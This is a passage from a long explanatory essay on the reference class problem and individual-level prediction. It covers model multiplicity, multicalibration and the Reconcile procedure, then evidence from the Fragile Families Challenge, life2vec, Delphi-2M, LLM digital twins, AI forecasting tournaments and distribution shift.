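Roth and Tolbert distinguish the individual reference class problem, which concerns a forecast for one person, from the reference class problem at scale, which concerns a model that forecasts for many people. They illustrate the individual problem with a rodeo, using numbers from the philosopher Renée Bolinger. Of the 1,000 people at the rodeo, 10 paid to get in. Nine of the ten Boy Scouts paid, as did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian scout. The chance that he paid is 1 per cent as a member of the crowd, 90 per cent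 as a scout and 67 per cent as a Canadian.

In fact, these numbers imply that Alfred paid. Nine scouts and two Canadians paid, but only ten people paid in total, so one of them must be both a scout and a Canadian, and only Alfred is both. If 11 people had paid, the counts would not determine whether Alfred was one of them, and the example would work as intended.

The reference class problem arises at scale if two models match the observed rates in every class anyone has checked but often make very different predictions for the same individual. Machine-learning researchers study this as model multiplicity. Roth and Tolbert reject Buchholz's argument in a footnote, arguing that equally accurate networks can often disagree.

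*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun, 2019) gives an example with 100 people, 25 for each combination of two features. The example's models are linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and predict "yes" if the total passes a threshold.

| Person has | Actual outcome | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | No | No | No | No | Yes |
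| A only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| B only | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Both | No | Yes | No | No | No |

Each model classifies 75 people correctly, and no linear classifier does better. Yet any two of the models give different predictions for 50 people, and no one gets the same prediction from all four. Cheng's criterion can't choose between them, because they have the same number of parameters and fit the records equally well.

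Marx and colleagues define two measures of such disagreement. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that could change by switching to a single competing model. Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction at least one competing model would change. They computed both for linear classifiers that predict which criminal defendants in the COMPAS dataset will reoffend. One model that was only 1 per cent less accurate than the best gave different predictions for over 17 per cent of people, and 44 per cent of people would get a different prediction from at least one such model.

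Accuracy limits how often two models can disagree. When they give different yes-or-no answers about a person, one of them must be wrong, so their rate of disagreement can't exceed the sum of their error rates. If each model is wrong for 10 per cent of people, they can disagree on at most 20 per cent.

But models can agree on every yes-or-no prediction and still give very different probabilities. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) illustrates this with two such classifiers, one of which puts one person's risk at 9.3 per cent and the other at 40.0 per cent. An insurer that sets premiums by risk would charge that person very different amounts depending on which classifier it used.

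The COMPAS results are not evidence about neural networks, though Roth and Tolbert cite them as such. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*. They trained 1,500 networks on five kinds of medical images, including X-rays and breast ultrasounds. For each combination of dataset and network design, they trained 50 networks that differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer. In the main experiments, a statistical test could distinguish only two of the 1,000 networks from the most accurate one in their group. A small test set can hide real differences, so the others may not have been equally good, but a hospital with the same data would have had no firm basis for choosing among them.

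The share of images on which the 50 networks were not unanimous ranged from 1.2 per cent, for one design on blood cells, to 50 per cent, for another on breast ultrasounds. Two randomly chosen networks would disagree less often, because these figures count every image on which even one of the 50 differed from the rest. When the networks disagree about a patient's image, the diagnosis can depend on the random number that started the training. A unanimous diagnosis could also be wrong, since all 50 networks sometimes made the same mistake.

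It is less clear whether larger networks disagree more. According to Lockfisch and colleagues, Emily Black and colleagues argued in 2022 that more complex models should disagree more because they vary more from one training run to the next. Lockfisch and colleagues compared networks with 5.3 million and 19.5 million parameters. On breast ultrasounds and retinal scans, the larger networks were 4.4 percentage points more accurate, and the share of images with a unanimous diagnosis rose by 12.8 and 9.9 points respectively. On X-rays, accuracy and overall agreement hardly changed, but 5.2 per cent of the images gained or lost a unanimous diagnosis. A hospital that upgraded its network could therefore get the same average performance but give uncertain diagnoses to different patients.

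Disagreement and error are even more closely linked if the networks' votes match the observed rates. Suppose 80 per cent of networks vote "disease" for each image in a group, and 80 per cent of those patients have it. A randomly chosen network is wrong 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32 per cent of the time, and two randomly chosen networks disagree equally often. Under that condition, disagreement falls only as fast as error does. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) examines more generally when models trained on separate samples from the same source will approximately agree on most cases.

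### Matching many reference classes at once

Checking models against observed rates can rule out some of them. The usual check is calibration, which requires that an event happen in about 30 per cent of the cases where the model gives it a 30 per cent chance. But this is a weak requirement. If 3 per cent of a population have a heart attack, a model that gives everyone a 3 per cent chance is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help a doctor decide whom to treat.

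In 2018, Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced a stronger requirement, multicalibration. Roth and Tolbert's version starts with a list of reference classes, which may overlap. Within each class, the model's average prediction must match the observed rate to within a chosen tolerance. The list can include classes defined by the model's own output, such as everyone for whom it predicts 20 per cent.

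To achieve this, a developer looks for a class in which the average prediction is wrong and shifts all the predictions in that class by the difference. Correcting one class can make the average prediction in another wrong, but each correction lowers the model's squared error, so the process has to end. The number of records needed grows with the logarithm of the number of classes, which only doubles when a thousand classes become a million. Measuring the rates of rare classes takes more data.

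With multicalibration, nobody has to choose between the classes of thirty-year-olds, residents of India and men with cancer, because one model can match the observed rates in all three. But this doesn't determine John Smith's own probability, as Venn's other example shows. In the version from the first section, 10 per cent of the English visitors to Madeira and 90 per cent of the consumptives did well. Here are two models' predicted chances of doing well.

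| Group | People | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| English but not consumptive | 950 | 5.3% | 10.5% |
| Consumptive but not English | 950 | 89.5% | 94.7% |
| Both | 50 | 100% | 0% |

Both models match the English rate and the consumptive rate exactly, so both are multicalibrated for those two classes. Yet the first predicts that Smith is certain to do well, and the second predicts that he is certain not to.

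Cynthia Dwork and colleagues generalised the idea in 2021 as outcome indistinguishability. One draws imaginary outcomes from a model's predicted probabilities and checks whether a given set of tests can distinguish them from real outcomes. Stricter versions give the tests access to the model's predictions or even its code. A test that only counts successes among the English and among the consumptives couldn't distinguish either Madeira model's outcomes from real ones. Counting successes among the 50 people who were both would rule out at least one of the models.

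### How disagreement shows which class to check

*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) bases a procedure called Reconcile on this last observation. Where two models disagree about enough people, those people form a reference class with an observable rate, and that rate can't match both models' predictions. In the Madeira example, Reconcile would look up what happened to the 50 people in the overlap. Reichenbach also recommended gathering statistics on overlaps, but a person with 1,000 attributes belongs to far too many overlapping classes to check them all, so Reconcile uses the models' disagreement to choose which to check.

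Suppose two models predict whether patients will return to hospital. For 20 per cent of patients, the first gives a probability of 0.7 and the second gives 0.3. They agree on everyone else. The hospital checks records that neither model trained on and finds that 60 per cent of these patients returned. On average, the first model's predictions for them were 0.1 too high and the second's were 0.3 too low.

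If a group makes up a share μ of the population and a model's average prediction for it is off by Δ, correcting all the model's predictions in the group by Δ lowers its mean squared error by exactly μΔ². The reduction is 0.2 × 0.3² = 0.018 for the second model and 0.2 × 0.1² = 0.002 for the first. Reconcile makes the larger correction first, so it raises the second model's predictions to 0.6, which leaves the models 0.1 apart. If the hospital wants agreement to within 0.05, a second round lowers the first model's predictions to 0.6 as well.

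The strength of the evidence against a model depends on the number of records. With 100 patients from the disputed group, the standard error of the observed rate is about five percentage points. The second model's prediction of 30 per cent is six standard errors from the observed rate, which rules it out. The first model's 70 per cent is only two away, so the hospital might want more records before correcting it.

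In practice, the predictions within a disputed group vary, and Reconcile shifts them all by the same amount. A correction of 0.3 would move one patient from 0.25 to 0.55 and another from 0.35 to 0.65. The procedure also separates the people for whom the first model's prediction is higher than the second's from those for whom it is lower, because opposite disagreements could otherwise cancel out. If the first model gave 0.7 to half the group and 0.3 to the other half, and the second model did the reverse, both would average 0.5, and an observed rate of 50 per cent would not refute either.

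The procedure must end, because each correction lowers a model's squared error by at least a fixed amount, and squared error can't fall below zero. Suppose two models differ by more than ε for a share α of the population. For at least half of those people, the same model gives the higher prediction. The models' average predictions for that group are more than ε apart, so at least one of them is wrong by ε/2 or more. Correcting that model lowers its squared error by at least α/2 × (ε/2)² = αε²/8.

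Roth and Tolbert give an example in which both models start with a squared error of at most 0.1, and the aim is agreement to within 0.05 on 95 per cent of cases, with 95 per cent confidence. They put the requirements at 800 rounds and at most 34,000 records, but these figures leave out large constant factors. With its constants included, the theorem of Roth and colleagues allows up to 25,600 rounds here, which a computer can still run easily. Their theorem for finite samples would need roughly a billion records to keep disagreement below 10 per cent of the population, because it has to cover every sequence of corrections that the procedure might make. The figure of 34,000 relies on adaptive data analysis, a set of techniques for safely reusing the same records over many rounds. These are all worst-case limits, and the hospital example took only two rounds, but 34,000 records have not been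 proven sufficient.

These limits do not depend on the number of features or the complexity of the models. Reconcile uses only the models' predictions and the outcomes, so its guarantee also applies to images and text, as *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) points out. The paper's experiments use five tabular datasets, including COMPAS.

The guarantee is compatible with the disagreement Lockfisch and colleagues measured, because their networks could be equally accurate and still have room to improve. Developers usually look for the best model of one type, such as a network with a fixed design, and several models of that type may tie. A corrected model may no longer belong to the type, since it is the original model plus a list of adjustments. Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, propose reconciling pairs of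 models around a particular case and correcting local biases and outliers that make good models diverge. They then train a single interpretable model to imitate the reconciled predictions.

### Agreement can still be wrong

Two models can agree after reconciliation and both be wrong. In the table of four linear classifiers, Model 1 predicts the outcome for all 50 people with feature A and Model 2 predicts it for none of them, while the observed rate is 50 per cent. Reconcile corrects both predictions to 0.5. The models then agree about all 100 people, but each still has a squared error of 0.125, down from 0.25.

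But everyone with only feature A has the outcome, and nobody with both features does, so the shared prediction of 0.5 is off by 0.5 for all 50 people. Reconcile doesn't separate these two groups because neither model gave them different predictions. Adding either of the other two classifiers would correct the prediction for one group and leave the other at 0.5.

Some disagreements may also remain. Roth and colleagues consider Kasey, one of the 1 per cent for whom two reconciled models still disagree, and admit that they can say nothing about his true probability. They argue that few people are in his position, so an institution can send such cases to a panel of experts or use whichever prediction is more favourable to the person. This is sensible, and resembles Lockfisch and colleagues' proposal that doctors review the images on which networks disagree. But it helps Kasey by taking the decision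 away from the models, and his probability remains as uncertain as before.

Kasey's own outcome can't settle the dispute. If one model gives him a 70 per cent chance of returning to hospital and another gives him 30 per cent, his return would somewhat favour the first but would hardly refute the second. The outcomes of a hundred patients with the same pair of predictions would be enough to refute at least one of the models.

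Another proposal by Roth and colleagues has the same limit. It describes a "contestable" model, which comes with a fixed set of records for judging challenges. Anyone can name a group of people and claim that the model's average prediction for them is wrong. If the group is large enough and the records show a big enough error, the operator has to correct the model. If the group is too small, the challenge fails, because a few records aren't enough to establish a rate. So Kasey can challenge the model's average prediction for a large enough group of people like him, but not its prediction for him alone.

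### Do individual probabilities exist?

Reconcile treats the models' outputs as estimates of individual probabilities, but it works whether or not those probabilities exist. Roth and colleagues allow for a deterministic world in which every true probability is 0 or 1. In that world, a model's output of 0.6 expresses uncertainty about the outcome.

The statistician Philip Dawid distinguishes two ways of thinking about individual risk. One starts with groups. For example, an insurer measures the death rate in a class that includes Alice and applies it to her. The other starts with individuals. A model gives each person a probability, and averaging these probabilities gives the rates for groups. The first approach requires choosing a class for Alice. The second avoids that choice, but several models may fit the data while giving her different probabilities. On either approach, the records don't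 determine a single number for her.

Roth and colleagues imagine two worlds. In one, every day has a 50 per cent chance of rain. In the other, God picked half the days at random before the start of time, and it is certain to rain on those days and certain not to on the others. Records of rain look the same in both worlds, as the heart-attack counts did in the first section, so we can't learn tomorrow's probability of rain from them.

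Dawid proved in 1985 that a weaker kind of uniqueness holds in the long run. If two forecasters both remain calibrated on every selection of days that a computer program could pick out, they must come to agree closely on all but a finite number of days. But the theorem only applies in the limit of infinite data, so on any finite set of days the two may differ widely. Even in the limit, the forecasts they agree on needn't be the true probabilities. If God's choices are random, no program can compute them, and the forecasters converge on 50 per cent, although no day in that world has a 50 per cent chance of rain.

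Another objection is that a model receives only a list of Alice's features, so its output is at best the rate among people with the same list, which is another reference class. Roth and colleagues reply that the list can include any missing facts. Even if it recorded the position of every molecule in her body, Reconcile would need no more data. That answers the worry about data, but new facts can still change the prediction. John Smith's chance of surviving the year looks very different once the list includes his cancer. Two models can agree about him using either list, so their agreement doesn't show which facts the probability should depend on.

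A forecaster who knew the individual probabilities would also find it hard to prove this without a rival for comparison. As Roth and colleagues explain, Alvaro Sandroni showed in 2003 that if a test of forecasts against outcomes is sure to pass such a forecaster, someone without that knowledge can pass it too. Tests that compare two forecasters can tell them apart. In the world where God picked the rainy days, someone who knew the list could predict each day correctly, while a rival kept giving 50 per cent. Someone who was guessing would have only about a one in a thousand chance of getting ten days right, so after ten days the rival would have good reason to give up the 50 per cent forecast.

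## How accurate are predictions about single people and one-off events?

A single outcome can rarely show that a predicted probability was wrong, so researchers test predictions about individuals by making thousands of them and averaging the errors. A model can accurately predict how often an outcome occurs in a group, or rank the group's members in roughly the right order, and still be wrong about most of them.

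### The Fragile Families Challenge

Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, invited researchers to predict six outcomes for American families with a fifteen-year-old child. These were the child's school grades and grit (perseverance), the household's material hardship, eviction, and whether the main carer lost a job or took part in job training. A study had followed the 4,242 families since the child's birth around 2000, and its data covered 12,942 variables for each family up to when the child was nine. The 160 teams received this data and the age-fifteen outcomes for half the families. The organisers scored the final entries on families whose outcomes they had withheld.

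The score was R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the model's squared error to the squared error from predicting the training average for everyone. A model that does no better than that average scores 0, and perfect predictions score 1. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. At an R² of 0.2, the typical error is only about a tenth smaller than it would be from predicting the average.

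The organisers compared the entries with a simple regression on four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, her marital status and her education when the child was born, and the same outcome (or something close to it) at age nine. The best entries were only somewhat better than the regression, which beat many of the others. Although the teams used very different methods, their predictions were closer to each other than the best ones were to the truth. They also tended to be wrong about the same families, such as those whose children had unusually high or low grades and those who lost their homes.

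A prediction with a low R² can still be useful for groups. About 6 per cent of families in the training data had been evicted, according to *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*. Suppose a model gives a tenth of families a 22 per cent risk of eviction and the rest a 4.2 per cent risk, and evictions then happen at exactly those rates. A housing charity could use this model to decide where to send its advisers, since the first group has about five times the risk of the second. But the model's R² is only 0.05. In the high-risk group, 78 per cent of families keep their homes, and 63 per cent of all evictions happen outside that group.

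### Irreducible error

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, investigated why the teenagers' grades were so hard to predict. They divided a model's expected squared error into two parts. If X is the list of a person's features, Y the outcome and f(X) the prediction, then

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E(Y | X))²].

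A model has to give the same prediction to everyone with the same list of features. The first term on the right, the irreducible error, is how much those people's outcomes vary around their average. The second term, the learning error, is how far the model's prediction is from that average. Better training can reduce only the learning error.

For a yes-or-no outcome that happens at rate p among people with the same features, the irreducible error is p(1 − p). If the available features can't separate the families in the eviction example any further, the model has no learning error, and 0.05 is the highest possible R² with those features.

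But irreducible error depends on the features, so it doesn't measure how much chance there is in the world. In the example where God picked the rainy days in advance, the irreducible error is 0.25 for a forecaster without the list and zero for one who has it. After the Challenge, Sara McLanahan, one of its organisers, said that either luck plays a major role in people's lives or social scientists' theories lack important variables, and that it was too early to know which (Princeton SPIA, 2020).

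Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to look for missing information, deliberately including many children whose grades the best model had predicted badly. Grades ran from 1 to 4. The model had predicted 3.15 for a boy they call Charles, who reported 1.75. He attended an online school, and that term he had been working in the basement, where he often played video games. His mother stopped this, and his grades recovered. Another child, Bella, began to struggle after her father died and her mother became depressed. Both events happened after she turned nine, so no survey up to that age could have recorded them.

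Other information existed by age nine, but the survey missed it or recorded it too coarsely. The model predicted that Lola's grades would average 3.04, and they averaged 3.75. When she was young, an elderly neighbour got her ready for school every morning, and her grandparents provided an address that got her into a better school. In the survey, Hennessey described herself as "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of four options. In the interview, she described physical fights and being thrown out of the house. The model predicted 2.71 for her, and she reported 1.25. Its data couldn't distinguish her from children with a milder version of the same problem.

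These explanations are plausible, and the lead interviewers didn't know the children's grades. But nearly any family can name something that affected a child's schoolwork, and 40 interviews can't show how much of the error was irreducible. Learning error was probably large too, because the teams had only 2,121 children with known grades to learn from. Even if an expert cut the features to 1,000, a linear model with only those features and their pairwise interactions would have 500,500 parameters. Data on more families would reduce only the learning error. Adding features could reduce the irreducible error but might increase the learning error, which is Reichenbach's trade-off between narrowness and reliability again.

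Researchers can try to estimate the lowest possible error from pairs of similar cases. If two children have identical records and grades of 2 and 4, any model must give them the same prediction, so its average error for the two is at least 1. *As good as it gets?* extends this reasoning to very similar but not identical cases, on the assumption that a model must give them similar predictions. But when each case has thousands of features, even the closest pairs may differ in ways that matter.

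### Deaths and diagnoses

National registers contain far more people than surveys do. *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues, 2023) describes life2vec, a model built from Danish registers covering about six million people. Life2vec is a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and it treats a life as a sequence of events such as diagnoses, salary payments and house moves. It used records from 2008 to 2015 to predict which people aged 30 to 55 would die in the following four years.

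The measure was a version of the correlation between yes-or-no predictions and outcomes, corrected for people who had emigrated or disappeared from the records. Life2vec scored 0.41, 11 per cent better than the baselines, which included life tables, logistic regression and simpler networks. The model did better for people with more health events on record, so missing information may have limited its performance for the others.

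If one person in 100 dies and the model predicts death for one person in 100, a correlation of 0.41 means that about 42 per cent of the people predicted to die will die, compared with 1 per cent of people picked at random. The other 58 per cent will live, and the model will also miss 58 per cent of all deaths.

Savcisens and colleagues concluded that accurate individual predictions are possible with detailed enough data, and contrasted their results with the Fragile Families Challenge. The contrast is smaller than it looks, because turning the yes-or-no predictions in this example into calibrated probabilities gives an R² of 0.41 squared, or 0.17, which is slightly below the best Fragile Families scores for grades and hardship. Life2vec's own probabilities could score higher, because they distinguish more than two levels of risk. The two projects also predicted different outcomes over different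 periods, so comparing their scores can't show that one kind of data is better in general.

A newer system, *LifeSentence* (2026), uses a language model to predict the next event in a person's life from a long-running panel survey. It correctly predicted both the type of event and the person's age when it happened in 35.3 per cent of cases, more than twice as often as the next-best model. It was less accurate for people in their twenties, when many events happen close together.

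In *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025) trained a network called Delphi-2M on 402,799 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study. It estimates a person's rates of death and of more than 1,000 diseases from their past diagnoses, sex, body mass, smoking and drinking. They tested it on about 100,000 other participants and measured how well it ranked people of the same age and sex. Their measure, the AUC, is the probability that someone who gets a diagnosis had a higher predicted risk than someone who doesn't, so guessing gives 0.5. Delphi-2M averaged 0.76, and 0.70 for diagnoses ten years ahead. It predicted cardiovascular disease and dementia about as well as the risk scores doctors already use, but a single blood marker predicted diabetes better.

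The AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, so halving everyone's predicted risk would leave it unchanged. A good ranking can also leave much uncertainty about each person. Suppose a disease affects one person in 100, and the scores of future patients and of everyone else follow bell curves of equal width. With an AUC of 0.76, the tenth of people with the highest scores will include about 38 per cent of the future patients. A screening programme could make good use of that ranking, though about 96 per cent of the people in the top tenth will not get the disease.

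Shmatko and colleagues also gave the model the histories of about 63,600 people up to age 60 and simulated one future for each. At ages 70 to 75, the simulated disease rates closely matched the real ones. But in the first simulated year, only 17 per cent of the diagnoses were correct for that person, compared with 12 to 13 per cent when the prediction used only age and sex. After 20 years, the model's figure was below 14 per cent.

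Both results are consistent with a good model. If everyone in a group has a 20 per cent risk and the model estimates that risk correctly, a simulated diagnosis will come true only 20 per cent of the time. Shmatko and colleagues acknowledge that chance strongly affects the predictions and that they are compatible with a range of outcomes for one person. However, the match in overall rates does not show whether the model assigned the right futures to the right people, because shuffling the simulated futures among the participants would leave those rates unchanged.

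### Digital twins of survey respondents

Researchers and companies also use language models as "digital twins". They give a model a person's earlier answers and ask it to respond to new questions as that person would. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested twins of 1,784 Americans in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. Each twin was based on the person's answers to more than 500 questions.

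They measured accuracy as 1 minus the average miss, as a share of the scale's range. If the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.833. They also calculated the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's for each outcome.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
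| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The hundreds of extra answers raised the correlation but made no significant difference to accuracy compared with the demographic facts. Peng and colleagues explain this with an example of two people from similar backgrounds who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model given only their demographics might predict 3 for both. Given their full histories, it might predict 3 and 5, which ranks them correctly but is still one point off for each person.

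The twins' answers also varied less than the people's in 154 of the 164 outcomes. The twins didn't predict group averages especially well either. Their average answer differed from the people's by 0.35 standard deviations, which Peng and colleagues compare to the error from surveying only about ten people.

An earlier study of twins based on two-hour interviews had found a much higher correlation, but it calculated the correlation across questions for each person. A twin can do well on that measure by reproducing preferences that most people share, such as preferring holidays to dental appointments, even if it has no information about the person. That study also divided the twins' accuracy by the accuracy with which people repeated their own answers, and got 85 per cent. This adjustment is reasonable, because people don't always give the same answer twice. In another study, the twins had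 an accuracy of 72 per cent, or 88 per cent after the adjustment, which implies about 82 per cent for people predicting themselves from their own earlier answers. But such figures also need a baseline, because in Peng and colleagues' table a model with no information about any individual scored 0.734.

Peng and colleagues also built twins on Centaur, a version of the Llama language model fine-tuned on large datasets to predict human behaviour. These did worse than twins built on GPT. The reason may be the older base model, the format of the questions or how much they differed from Centaur's training data, so the result is only weak evidence against Centaur on the experiments it was designed for. Still, learning how people usually choose in an experiment is a different task from learning how one person departs from the usual choice.

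Newer language models haven't removed the gap between predicting groups and predicting individuals. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built personas from answers that members of a Dutch panel gave before 2023, then tested them on the same people's later answers, using a sample of 500 respondents for each task. On the panel's regular questionnaires, GPT-5.4 chose the respondent's exact answer 47.8 per cent of the time with no personal information, 50.7 per cent with background facts such as age and income, and 53.1 per cent when it also had a profile and relevant earlier answers.

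The distribution of answers to each question improved much more. Its distance from the real distribution fell from 0.530 to 0.306 (zero would mean the two were identical). A survey designer might therefore use the personas to test which questions will split opinion, but the personas would be a poor substitute for asking a particular respondent. They were least accurate for people with rare patterns of answers. Jia and colleagues also sorted the real respondents and the personas into groups with similar answers. In most settings, the persona groups had almost nothing in common with the real ones.

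*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) gives a related reason not to rely on average error. When language models predicted people's personality scores from their writing, many models stayed close to the population average or to their own default guesses. Most people score near the average, so these predictions have a low error even without any knowledge of the individual. GPT-4 was the clearest exception, but only for some traits.

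### Language models as forecasters of world events

There aren't thousands of nearly identical records for elections and wars, so language-model forecasters search for news and data about a question, then estimate a probability. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) describes a system from the company Preseen that read election results in Amharic for a question about Ethiopia and followed Vatican newsletters for one about the Pope's travels. Its author, who works with Preseen, thinks the main advantage of such systems is having time to base almost every part of a forecast on historical frequencies. The systems still have to choose which past events to count.

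A test can't show how well a model predicts if the model already had access to the outcome. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* explains that developers often practise on past questions by giving a model only the data available at the time. But if the model's training data run past that date, they may include the answer. Metaculus (2026), a forecasting platform, avoids this problem in its FutureEval benchmark by using questions whose answers nobody knows yet.

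When Metaculus launched FutureEval in February 2026, its professional forecasters still outperformed AI systems. Metaculus projected that AI could overtake its wider community by April and the professionals by mid-2027. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI systems had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench, its regularly updated set of questions. According to Telling the Future, "parity" meant that the difference was not statistically significant, so there could still be a small one. Hindustan Times describes the human forecasters as superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. In a 2015 study, superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could tell which events would happen as reliably as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead.

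On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants. Other AI systems came second and fifth, and humans came third and fourth.

Winning a tournament is weaker evidence of skill than it sounds, because each question reveals very little about how good a forecaster is. If 50 unrelated events each have a 70 per cent chance of happening, and one forecaster always says 70 per cent while another always says 60 per cent, the second will still have the lower squared error about 22 per cent of the time. With hundreds of entrants, it is also more likely that someone will finish first by luck. Telling the Future compares the recent tournaments to exhibition matches out of similar caution. But AI systems took three of the top five places, Preseen's system came third in the spring, and ForecastBench gives similar results, so luck alone is an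 unlikely explanation.

These scores are averages over many questions, even though each question concerns a one-off event. Anyone who trusts an AI's forecast because of its record is assuming that the new question belongs to the same class as the ones it has already answered. That assumption is reasonable for an ordinary Metaculus question, but less reasonable for a different kind of question.

Conditional questions ask how likely an event is if some condition holds, for example a stock market crash if the Democrats win the next election. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that, about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems significantly worse at these than at ordinary questions. Experts consulted for the article expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind the best superforecasters. Policymakers usually want to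 know whether the condition would cause the event, which is harder still. If a city cuts its police budget, a forecaster can compare a prediction with the crime rate that follows, but nobody can observe the rate the city would have had without the cut.

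## When do predictions for unfamiliar cases fail, and can the failure be foreseen?

A model's record shows how well it predicts cases like the ones in that record. A new case may be another individual from the same population, such as the next patient at the hospital that supplied the training data. It may be a new combination of familiar parts, such as the second section's example of the first person with both A and B. Or it may come from a changed population, such as patients at another hospital, or at the same hospital after a new disease arrives. Researchers call a change in the population "distribution shift".

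### What an ordinary test can promise

A random test sample, like an opinion poll, lets us estimate a network's accuracy on new individuals from the same population. If a network diagnoses 900 of 1,000 randomly chosen test patients correctly, the standard error is about one percentage point, so its accuracy on further patients is very likely between 88 and 92 per cent. This is true however the network reaches its diagnoses. But the calculation assumes that the test patients and the later ones come from the same source, so we can't use it to estimate accuracy at another hospital.

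Some failures under distribution shift are easy to foresee. Suppose a network makes correct predictions for 95 per cent of younger patients and 60 per cent of older ones. Its accuracy will be 91.5 per cent at a hospital where nine in ten patients are young, and 63.5 per cent at a second hospital where nine in ten are old. The second hospital can work this out in advance if the network's test results were reported separately for the two age groups.

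Predictions can also be corrected for a change in how common a disease is. Suppose a sign appears in 90 per cent of people with the disease and 10 per cent of people without it. At a hospital where half the patients have the disease, 90 per cent of those with the sign are ill. At a clinic where one patient in 100 has the disease, only 8 per cent of those with the sign are ill, but a network trained at the hospital will still predict 90 per cent. The clinic can correct this by multiplying the network's odds of 9 to 1 by the odds that a patient at the clinic is ill, 1 to 99, which gives 1 to 11. This works only if the sign still appears in the same percentage of people with the disease, and the same percentage of people without it, as before. If a new treatment changes how the features relate to the outcome, the new patients may look exactly like the old ones, and the change can be detected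 only from their outcomes.

A network can also fail outside the range of its training data. Suppose an outcome is the square of some measurement, which runs from 0 to 10 in the training data. A network that computes weighted sums and replaces negative ones with zero can fit the curve closely in that range, but far enough outside it, its predictions follow a straight line. If they keep the slope the curve has at 10, the network predicts 300 for a measurement of 20, when the right answer is 400.

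*The Extrapolation Problem*, a forum post from the time of the language model GPT-3, claimed that the methods of the day could not overcome this limit with any amount of data. One commenter objected that a large enough network can approximate any function, but others replied that the theorems showing this cover only a bounded range of inputs. A better objection in the discussion was that pretraining can give a network useful expectations about new data. For example, a network that has seen many curves may recognise a parabola and continue it correctly.

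### Shortcuts and underspecification

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the outcome in the training data but has no stable connection with that outcome. Suppose a hospital uses a portable X-ray machine mainly for its sickest patients, and the machine leaves a mark on each image. A network that relies on the mark classifies 90 per cent of patients correctly as having pneumonia or not, while one that relies on shadows in the lungs classifies 85 per cent correctly. The first network will therefore score higher when tested on other patients from the same hospital. At a hospital that uses portable machines for everyone, it will diagnose pneumonia in every patient. If one in ten patients there has pneumonia, it will be right about only 10 per cent of them, while the network that relies on shadows may still be right about 85 per cent. Testing more patients from the first hospital would add evidence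 in favour of the network that does worse at the second.

Sometimes the ordinary test can't distinguish between the candidates at all. In the third section's example, where the heart patients all wore red wristbands, weights of 2 and 0, 1 and 1, or 0 and 2 for the condition and the wristband give identical predictions at that hospital. For a patient with the condition but no wristband, they predict two, one, and zero extra days in hospital, respectively.

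In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained networks that differed only in the random numbers used in training. The networks scored equally well on the ordinary test but differently on stress tests, which deliberately change the cases, for example by pixelating photographs or using retinal images from a type of camera missing from the training data. They called this underspecification. Lockfisch and colleagues' networks disagreed about individual patients from one population, whereas in this study even average accuracy differed once the population changed. A hospital can use a stress test to choose between networks, but only for the changes that somebody thought to test.

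### New combinations of familiar parts

Puzzles with an unfamiliar rule are one way to test new combinations. In ARC-AGI-1, which the researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019, the solver sees a few coloured grids before and after an unknown transformation and must apply it to another grid. The puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, require several steps or several interacting rules. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that, in a competition with limited computing power, the 2024 winner scored 55.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and the 2025 winner 24 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that by July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4 per cent on ARC-AGI-2.

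These scores may overstate how well models handle new combinations. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on the third version of the benchmark, describes how a developer could have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, solve them and train on the successful solutions. With enough of these, a new puzzle is another individual from a familiar population. The foundation suspects that this has happened, whether or not anyone intended it. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning used the benchmark's numbering of colours, such as 3 for green, although the prompt had not given it. That is good evidence that the training data contained ARC puzzles, but it doesn't show how much they raised the score.

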